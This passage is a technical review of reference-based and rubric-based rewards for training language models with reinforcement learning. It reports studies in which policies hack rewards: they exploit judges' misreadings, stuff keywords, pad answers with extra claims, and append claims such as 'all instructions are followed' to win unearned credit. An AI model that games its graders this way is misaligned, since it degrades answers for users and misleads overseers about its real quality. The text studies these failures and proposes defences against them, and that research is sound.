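*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports more favourable results. Models that improved themselves using a judge with references did better than models fine-tuned directly on the references, and better than models whose judge had no references. They did about as well as models trained with ArmoRM, a strong reward model. References can evidently add useful information to an open-ended reward, even though they don't remove the judge's biases.

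### Rewarding closeness to the reference

Some rewards measure only how similar an answer is to the reference, not how good it is. BLEU, a machine translation metric, is a simple example. It counts how many of the answer's single words and two- to four-word sequences also appear in the reference, and it penalizes answers shorter than the reference.

Suppose the question is when and where Britain and the United States signed their peace treaty after the American War of Independence. The reference answer is "Britain and the United States signed the peace treaty in Paris in September 1783." The table uses a simplified BLEU, which is the geometric mean of the share of an answer's single words that match the reference and the share of its pairs of neighbouring words that do.

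| Answer | Words matched | Pairs matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Britain and the United States signed the peace treaty in London in September 1782." (wrong) | 12 of 14 | 10 of 13 | 0.81 |
| "In September 1783, negotiators from both countries met in Paris and put their names to it." (right) | 6 of 16 | 3 of 15 | 0.27 |

The wrong answer scores three times as high as the right one. Correcting its two errors would raise its score by only 0.19, while the gap between the two answers is 0.54. Style is also easier to learn than facts, because the same habits work on every prompt while the facts change each time. If a group contained two rollouts like the wrong answer and two like the right one, GRPO would reinforce the wrong ones.

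The same arithmetic gives some protection against padding. A policy that produced the reference followed by 14 words of unmatched filler would score 0.49 instead of 1.00, so the runaway length in *Echo-N1* would lower the score here.

BLEU is crude, but it can be a useful reward. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts and compared BLEU with a trained reward model and with direct fine-tuning on the references. The table shows average scores on four chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the held-out judge.

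| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | RL with reward model | RL with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. They rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the one trained with a reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. The BLEU-trained model also did better on two of three tests of factual accuracy.

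The treaty example may overstate the danger because a group of rollouts rarely mixes styles so neatly. Once every rollout follows the references' style, they all get the same style bonus, which cancels when the group mean is subtracted. The remaining differences include facts and harmless choices of wording. If this is right, imitation partly limits itself, but by then the policy may have lost other good ways of organizing an answer.

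The other closeness rewards have related weaknesses. BERTScore compares the meanings of words instead of their exact forms, so it can recognize a paraphrase, but it may lower the score only slightly when an answer has "London" where the reference has "Paris", because both are capital cities. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore as one of four reward terms in GRPO. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) states that metrics based on word overlap or similar meaning correlate poorly with human preferences for long answers.

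The reward can also be the likelihood of the reference, which is the probability that the policy would write the reference text after its own reasoning. Most words in a long reference carry no crucial fact, so the policy can raise this likelihood by making the usual phrasing more predictable. In an invented example, a reference has 100 tokens, and three of them carry the facts. Raising the probability of each of the other 97 from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 17.7 to the log-likelihood, while raising each of the three factual tokens from 0.1 to 0.9 adds only 6.6. This kind of imbalance will be common in long references.

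### Imitating a reference policy

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) make similarity to another policy the explicit goal. Their reward model, POLAR, first learns to tell whether two answers to a prompt come from the same language model. People then rank three answers from one model. The best serves as the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst. During policy training, POLAR scores each rollout against a reference answer.

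A model's style can reveal its identity, so a policy could presumably raise its score by copying that style alone. The human rankings should reduce this problem, because all three answers come from one model and so differ less in style.

In theory, imitation also sets a ceiling. Dou and colleagues start from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. In that setting, the reward that leads to a target policy π* is, up to a constant for each prompt,

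β × log(π*(answer) / π_init(answer))

where π_init is the initial policy and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this reward is the target itself, and a policy that answers better than the target scores lower on the penalized objective.

Training with POLAR-7B raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, while training with WorldPM raised it to 49.6. Many of these benchmarks test mathematics, coding or knowledge, so a change of style alone probably can't explain the gain. In an ablation with another policy, InternLM3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained without references or the first stage of training raised the average from 56.5 to 59.7. Adding references raised it to 60.8, and adding the first stage as well raised it to 63.2. References helped, but less than the first stage did.

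Fine-tuning InternLM3-8B directly on the same references left its average at 56.4, lower than with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reproducing the references' text isn't enough to match the reinforcement learning result.

### How much do policies imitate?

Measuring imitation directly would mean tracking whether the policy's answers become more like the references in length, format and phrasing during training. It would also require checking how varied the answers to one prompt remain, and whether quality levels off once it matches that of the references. The studies above cover only parts of this.

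A policy rewarded for closeness to reference answers can develop a habit that it didn't copy from them. In *BLEUBERI*, 27% of the answers from the trained Qwen2.5-7B and 52% of those from the 3B model began with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a habit already latent in the models. Training with the reward model similarly made "Sure!" more common.

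The evidence on diversity is weaker. On a set of creative tasks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 after training with BLEU, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 after fine-tuning. This suggests BLEU did not harm creative quality much. But the benchmark grades answers one at a time, so a policy that wrote nearly the same kind of story for every prompt could still score well.

The possible ceiling is hard to test with weak policies. *BLEUBERI* trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and took some references from much stronger models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A small policy can improve for a long time before it reaches that level. The ceiling would matter more for a policy already about as good as its references, which neither *BLEUBERI* nor the main POLAR results test.

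Yue and Vance provide indirect evidence that what a policy absorbs from a reference generalizes more easily when it is form than when it is fact, though their experiments used short factual answers. The judge with reference answers corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions, but a grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

### Possible remedies

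The most thoroughly tested remedy is to use several references, so that a good answer can match any of them. On fixed pairs of answers, BLEU with five references agreed with human preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. Chang and colleagues also trained a policy with five references, and it outperformed most of the policies trained with a single reference from the same set.

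However, adding references doesn't guarantee the right ranking. Suppose the treaty question had a second reference: "In September 1783, diplomats from both countries met in Paris and signed it." The right answer's score would rise from 0.27 to 0.61, but the wrong answer would still score 0.81 because it matches the first reference.

The quality and length of the references also matter. With a single reference from the small Qwen2.5-0.5B, BLEU agreed with people only 60.9% of the time, less often than simply picking the longer answer did. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because Gemini's were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared. A developer could therefore choose references that are correct and close to the desired length, since the policy may adopt that length.

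*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) instead adds the reference to the group of rollouts in GRPO. Suppose four trivial rollouts each earn 0.2 and the reference earns 0.8. Without the reference, all four advantages are zero. Adding it raises the mean to 0.32 and gives each trivial rollout an advantage of −0.5. This discourages trivial answers only if the reward ranks the reference above them.

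Another option is to extract the facts from the reference and check the answer against each one. In the treaty example, the facts are the place, the month and the year. The right answer gets all three and the wrong answer gets only the month, so the ranking is correct regardless of how the answers are worded. Such a list is a simple rubric, and it inherits any errors or omissions in the reference.

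Developers could also hide the style by having another model rewrite both the reference and the policy's answer in the same plain format before the judge sees them. The judge then couldn't reward headings, tone or a familiar opening. But the rewriting model might correct a mistake or drop an important qualification, and a policy could learn to write answers that improve when rewritten. Fact extraction and rewriting could plausibly help under reinforcement learning, but none of the training runs described above tested either.

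## Do rubrics hold up, or does the policy learn to satisfy them without answering better?

Rubrics can list the facts in a reference answer and also penalize faults. Developers use them as rewards in fields such as medicine and writing, where a good answer can take many forms. But a policy can raise its rubric reward without answering better. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet every criterion on a list that omits much of what makes an answer good.

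### How a rubric becomes a reward

The judge marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or unmet (g = 0). A positive weight w is for something the answer should do, and a negative weight is for something it should avoid. The reward is the weighted share of criteria on which the answer does well:

reward = (Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria) / Σ |w| over all criteria

Another common version subtracts the penalties, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and sets negative scores to zero. If no score is negative, the two versions differ only by a scale factor and a constant, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

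Suppose someone has twisted an ankle and asks whether they need an X-ray. The table applies an invented rubric to three answers. Answer 2 adds three topics to answer 1, and one addition is false advice to hold ice directly against the skin for an hour, which can injure the skin. Answer 3 is answer 2 without the advice about X-rays.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
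| Says to get an X-ray if the person cannot take four steps | +6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends rest and raising the foot | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses ice | +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses pain relief | +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses exercises for recovery | +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a false medical claim | −2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.55** | **0.90** | **0.60** |

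The judge makes no mistakes here. It identifies the false claim and applies the penalty, but the three extra topics add 9 points and the penalty subtracts only 2. The penalty also applies only once, so further false claims don't lower the score. The penalty would have to exceed 9 points, a third of the total weight, for answer 1 to score higher than answer 2. Even answer 3, which never addresses the question, scores higher than answer 1.

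The formula also gives the same reward for easy and hard criteria of equal weight. If the policy becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet a criterion, its expected reward rises by a tenth of that criterion's share of the weight, whether meeting it takes clinical judgment or a stock sentence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues from this that it is rational for a policy to target the criteria that are easiest to meet.

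### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

The most detailed measurements of what happens in training come from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three held-out judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

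On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the held-out judges on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and it mostly erred by crediting criteria it should have rejected. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts wrongly credited a criterion and 4.4% wrongly rejected one.

To track the errors during training, the researchers defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three held-out judges reject. If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight, and all three held-out judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%. The researchers regard it as a lower bound, because a criterion isn't counted if even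 one held-out judge approves it.

| Prompts | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. But on the medical prompts, the reward computed from the held-out judges' verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. With the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close throughout. The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

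The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. The judge's random errors also produce new credits, and they make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. The widening gap between the two rewards is better evidence that the policy is learning to fool the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of all criteria, not only newly credited ones, that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects.

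Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

| Training step | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then declined. The paper reports that this policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from the published scores is about 19%. Its final score was still well above the untrained model's, so the weak judge's reward was useful for a while. The other policy levelled off after step 350 without a clear decline.

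The held-out judges also make mistakes. The researchers measured how well all five judges agreed with medical and science experts on an older set of answers from GPT-4 models, using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100. The held-out judges scored 79.4 to 81.3. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80 in both fields, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Because the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the held-out judges did, some of the 15% to 28% exploitation in its runs may be disagreement between equally reliable judges. That explanation is less convincing for the weak judge, which agreed clearly less with the experts and whose exploitation rate rose steeply in medicine.

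### How a judge credits criteria the answer doesn't meet

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion that all three held-out judges rejected. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples below apply these types to the ankle question.

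| Type of error | Share | Example criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial match | 36.0% | Says how long to apply ice and warns against putting it on bare skin | The time alone |
| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6% | Recommends raising the foot and explains why | The recommendation without the reason |
| Imprecise match | 29.4% | Says to get an X-ray if the person cannot take four steps | A general paragraph about X-rays |

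The proportions of the different error types hardly changed during training or between fields. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in a similar mix. The policy gained from many small lapses in the judge's reading, all present from the start, rather than converging on a single trick like the contentless replies in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The researchers conclude that such lapses are a basic limitation of grading with rubrics. The mix may also have looked stable partly because one model sorted every case into a fixed set of categories.

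Some imprecise matches may reflect keyword stuffing, putting the terms a grader looks for into an answer without saying anything useful about them. The study's closest category to this is topical matching, a subtype of imprecise match in which the judge checks only that the answer covers the right topic. It accounts for 21.1% of all cases.

Topical matching and keyword stuffing overlap, but each can occur without the other. Topical matching includes sincere answers that discuss the subject at length but get the required claim wrong. Keyword stuffing can succeed without any error by the judge, because a sentence that only mentions ice may satisfy "Discusses ice". The 21.1% is a share of the judge's errors, so it doesn't estimate how often the policy stuffed keywords.

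Crude keyword stuffing is easy to catch. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives the example of a company description that must use the word "innovation" at least three times. An answer that repeats the word while describing a failing business passes an automatic word count, but a rubric that also scores coherence can penalize it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* directly tests a subtler form of rubric gaming by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring how the weighted rubric reward changes.

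| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about one point, so only the first edit had a clear effect. An answer could receive a higher reward after losing its most important advice and gaining the name of a drug or disease.

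The effect of naming an item depends on the criteria. In medicine, it raised the reward 32% as much as adding real but unrequested information did, and in dialogue, 13% as much. In writing and science, it did not measurably raise the reward. The science criteria asked for things like a derivation, which naming an item does not provide, and 195 of the 300 edits left the reward unchanged.

### A rubric that omits what matters

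A stronger judge can reduce false credits, but it can't enforce a standard that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on their best medical policy, which they trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The three held-out judges compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without.

Three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both comparisons had a clear majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these (70%) the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The same three models judged both comparisons, so the reversal can't be due to a weaker judge.

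Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several aspects of quality.

| Aspect | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

However, these judges' instructions weren't neutral about length. They required a separate conciseness score and a lower score for a long list with several errors than for a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers.

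The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste. Answers grew from an average of 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with how well an answer met the criteria for including things. The trained policy apparently made more errors mainly because it made more claims, much like answer 2 in the ankle example.

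The researchers suspect that the rubrics encouraged this. They used a language model to classify each of 12,956 criteria as rewarding either the presence of something or the absence of a fault.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
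| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No breach of a specific constraint | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The largest gains were in safety disclaimers and topic mentions, which require little knowledge of the case. Specific claims carried almost half of the weight but improved much less. This fits the prediction that a policy will gain the easiest points first.

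The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts that an answer should contain, but not every way it might be false, misleading or off the point. A single criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" covers many of these failures, but it requires the judge to check every claim, and it usually has a small weight.

Absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, which allows a rough comparison. The trained policy's overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own prompts. The smaller fall is consistent with their explanation, though the prompts also differ in other ways. The policy's HealthBench score rose by about half over the same training, so a benchmark that uses rubrics can fail to detect the same loss of quality that the reward fails to detect.

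A stronger training judge still helped. In medicine, overall quality dropped 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it dropped 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. They also acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is correlational, since they didn't retrain a policy with more weight on absence criteria.

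### Missing penalties or the weighted sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a different cause, adding up separate verdicts, and tests it with three training runs per reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that groups of physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. A held-out judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both.

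| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |

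With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by 28.1. In response to the test prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

Shorter answers and higher weights on the critical criteria hardly helped. Converting the judge's verdicts into a reward differently, without rewording any criterion, recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 points lost, so the weighted sum explains part of the loss. Missing penalties could account for some of the remaining two thirds or so, since no criterion forbade burying the important advice, and neither regrouping nor an overall score adds one. The two explanations can both be true, and the repairs that follow from them are rewriting the rubric, combining its verdicts differently, or varying the criteria during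 training, as *Rubric Dropout* does. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs omissions in the rubric before training starts.

The damage doesn't occur in every field. Two judges that weren't given a rubric compared the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the weighted sum. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, counting only comparisons where the judge had a consistent preference.

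| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that a policy may integrate new material into the text instead of appending it. On science tasks, the two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers. Preferences given without a rubric are therefore not a reliable measure of quality either, which weakens any conclusion that depends on one such judge. The medical result is firmer because judges from several model families agree on it in both studies.

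### What developers found in their own rubric training

Developers also encountered reward hacking while using rubrics to improve models. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early experiments, the policy added statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave those answers undeserved credit.

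The researchers fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people on held-out examples from 0.515 to 0.728 (F1, on a scale from 0 to 1). They also added two criteria to every rubric: whether the answer was free of odd artifacts, such as very long self-evaluation, and whether its last sentence was complete.

Two sample answers show the behavior these changes were meant to prevent. One prompt asked for a few number jokes for a kindergarten class. A policy trained without the extra criteria followed most jokes with a note on the requirements they met, then revised one joke and repeated the whole set several times. The policy trained with the criteria gave five jokes and stopped. Another prompt asked for a party invitation with only five exclamation points. A policy trained with the original judge wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation points, and rewrote it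 repeatedly.

He and colleagues say that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give examples rather than counts. Both criteria check for the absence of behaviour the researchers had already seen. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group similarly added criteria against reward hacking they had observed, such as sycophancy. Criteria like these can stop a trick only after someone has noticed it.

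He and colleagues also compared ways of combining the verdicts. A reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise raised the share of fully compliant answers on their benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%, while rewarding the fraction of criteria met raised it to only 53.6%. This is evidence against adding up separate verdicts, but the benchmark also uses the all-or-nothing rule, which favours a policy trained on that rule. The fractional reward also did better on one of the three categories, instructions carried over from earlier turns (64.4% compared with 56.4%).

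An all-or-nothing reward also gives no training signal when no rollout meets every criterion. All three answers to the ankle question would score zero, so GRPO could not favour the short, correct answer over the one that never mentions X-rays.

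## Can changing the rubric during training keep it useful?

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any criterion that every rollout meets. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and all four rollouts in a group meet the same nine. On the tenth, the judge wrongly credits one rollout for only mentioning the topic. The rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, so the judge's one mistake determines the whole update for that prompt. The rollouts may also differ in ways that the rubric omits and the reward therefore doesn't reflect, such as whether they contain a false claim.

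Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derive a limit on the damage from omissions. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in the policy update is at most

√(E‖∇ log π(answer)‖²) × total weight of the missing criteria

Adding missing criteria lowers this limit. The derivation assumes that the judge grades the included criteria correctly, so it covers omissions but not misreadings.

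### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of each prompt's criteria at every training step and computes the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. All rollouts for a prompt in a step share the same subset, so their rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore earns no reward at many steps.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science prompts, whose rubrics averaged about 30 and 27 criteria, respectively. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to separate prompts from HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, and ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. Claude's grades were therefore independent of both the training judge and the training rubrics, although Claude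 still graded with rubrics.

With a fixed rubric, the held-out score of the 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the held-out score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600. Between steps 400 and 600, the average reward on the training prompts was 98% in medicine and 95% in science, so there were few real differences between answers left for the rubrics to reward.

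The table shows the average held-out score over those last 200 steps.

| Policy | Fixed rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly large, but those in medicine could be chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single run. A repeat of the 4B medical run with 50% dropped scored 23.1, almost the same as with the fixed rubric.

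They also tried five dropout rates on the 8B medical policy and concluded that 30% to 50% works best. As the rate rose from 20% to 60%, the scores were 28.7, 29.2, 28.5, 30.1 and 27.7. These scores differ by less than those of the two identical 4B runs, so the evidence for the 30% to 50% range is weak. A plausible explanation for the drop at 60% is that too few criteria remain to cover what matters.

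Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, so removing criteria at random may not remove the requirement. For example, one medical prompt asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria require the answer to say that the injury becomes uncommon after about age five. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being removed at each training step, all three are removed in only 12.5% of steps (0.5³). In the other 87.5%, the policy still gets some reward for including that statement.

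Block Dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording before training and keeps or drops each group as a whole. At a dropout rate of 50%, the requirement then disappears about half the time. This raised the held-out score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of field and model size. The largest gain, for the 4B medical policy, comes from comparing the second run of each method; comparing the first runs gives a loss of 1.1 points.

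### Why might random removal help?

Randomly removing criteria doesn't change which answers score higher on average, at least before GRPO normalizes the rewards. In the ankle example, the five positive criteria give 6 points for advice about X-rays and 3 points each for rest, ice, pain relief and exercises. With all five criteria in place, Answer 1 covers X-rays and rest and scores 9, while Answer 3 covers everything except X-rays and scores 12.

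If dropout keeps three of the five criteria, each criterion appears in six of the ten possible subsets. The average scores are therefore 0.6 times the full scores, or 5.4 and 7.2.

| Criteria kept | Subsets | Answer 1's score minus answer 3's |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, rest and one of the other three | 3 | +3 |
| X-rays and two of the other three | 3 | 0 |
| Rest and two of the other three | 3 | −6 |
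| Ice, pain relief and exercises | 1 | −9 |

The average difference is −1.8, which is 0.6 times the full difference of −3. Dropout therefore can't add a missing criterion or correct a bad weight, and answer 3 still wins on average even though it doesn't address the question.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation breaks this proportionality. In a group containing only these two answers, the higher score gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, however large the gap. With the full rubric, answer 1 always gets −1. With dropout, it gets +1 in three subsets, 0 in three and −1 in four, for an average of −0.1. The change helps in this example, but it would do harm if the judge misread the 6-point criterion.

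The researchers' explanation is that dropout makes the advantage noisiest for answers whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion, which should slow the learning of shortcuts more than that of broad improvements. They treat this as an intuition and note that their derivation applies only before GRPO's division.

Dropout may also delay hacking rather than prevent it. When a single criterion separates the rollouts, removing it leaves them with identical rewards, so GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt. At a dropout rate of 50%, this would cancel about half of the updates that come from one misread criterion, but the policy might still learn the same tricks from the rest.

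To test whether dropout only delays hacking, the researchers compared runs at points where the training judge had credited the same share of criteria that the held-out judge rejected. In medicine, at a share of 40%, the held-out score was 31.3% with half the criteria dropped and 28.5% with the fixed rubric. In science, at 35%, the scores were 52.5% and 50.8%. This suggests that dropout does more than delay hacking. But the science advantage is 1.7 points in this comparison and 7.0 at equal training time, so delay could explain much of the 7.0-point advantage. A fixed-rubric run with a lower learning rate would be a useful further test.

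### Writing new criteria as the policy changes

Rezaei and colleagues add new criteria at every training step, whereas dropout only varies the use of existing ones. For each prompt, their system pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a comparison model, either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step. Another model, o3-mini, lists differences between the paired answers that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones.

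The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 1,500 general prompts and on 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics. Each run lasted three epochs and used GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. The table shows results on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with known answers). The GPQA figures come from the policies trained on expert prompts.

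| Training reward | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Plus one general list for all prompts | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

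The human-written rubric raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the whole gain disappeared after adjusting for answer length. New criteria drawn from comparisons added 8.6 points to the raw win rate but only 2.4 to the length-adjusted one, so most of their apparent benefit on AlpacaEval also came from longer answers.

Two other checks depend less on the training judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which didn't see the rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one on 68.2% of new general prompts, compared with 62.2% for the model trained with a fixed rubric. Accuracy on GPQA, which is scored without a judge, rose by 1.9 points. These results show that the final policy was better, but not whether it exploited the training judge less, because the reported training curves were scored by the same judge that supplied the reward.

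In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses search results to write criteria for each question, which stay in place throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 also reads all the rollouts for a question, including what their searches found, and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information that the existing rubric doesn't cover, and others penalize faults such as copying source text word for word to raise the citation score.

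Searching makes the criteria more specific, so an answer is less likely to satisfy them just by mentioning a topic. Of the criteria written without a search, 22% named particular content the answer should contain, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of those added during training.

In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey of a method that combines search with text generation. Some rollouts unexpectedly contained Python code. A fixed rubric had no criterion against this, but the evolving rubric added a penalty for it, and the code became less common.

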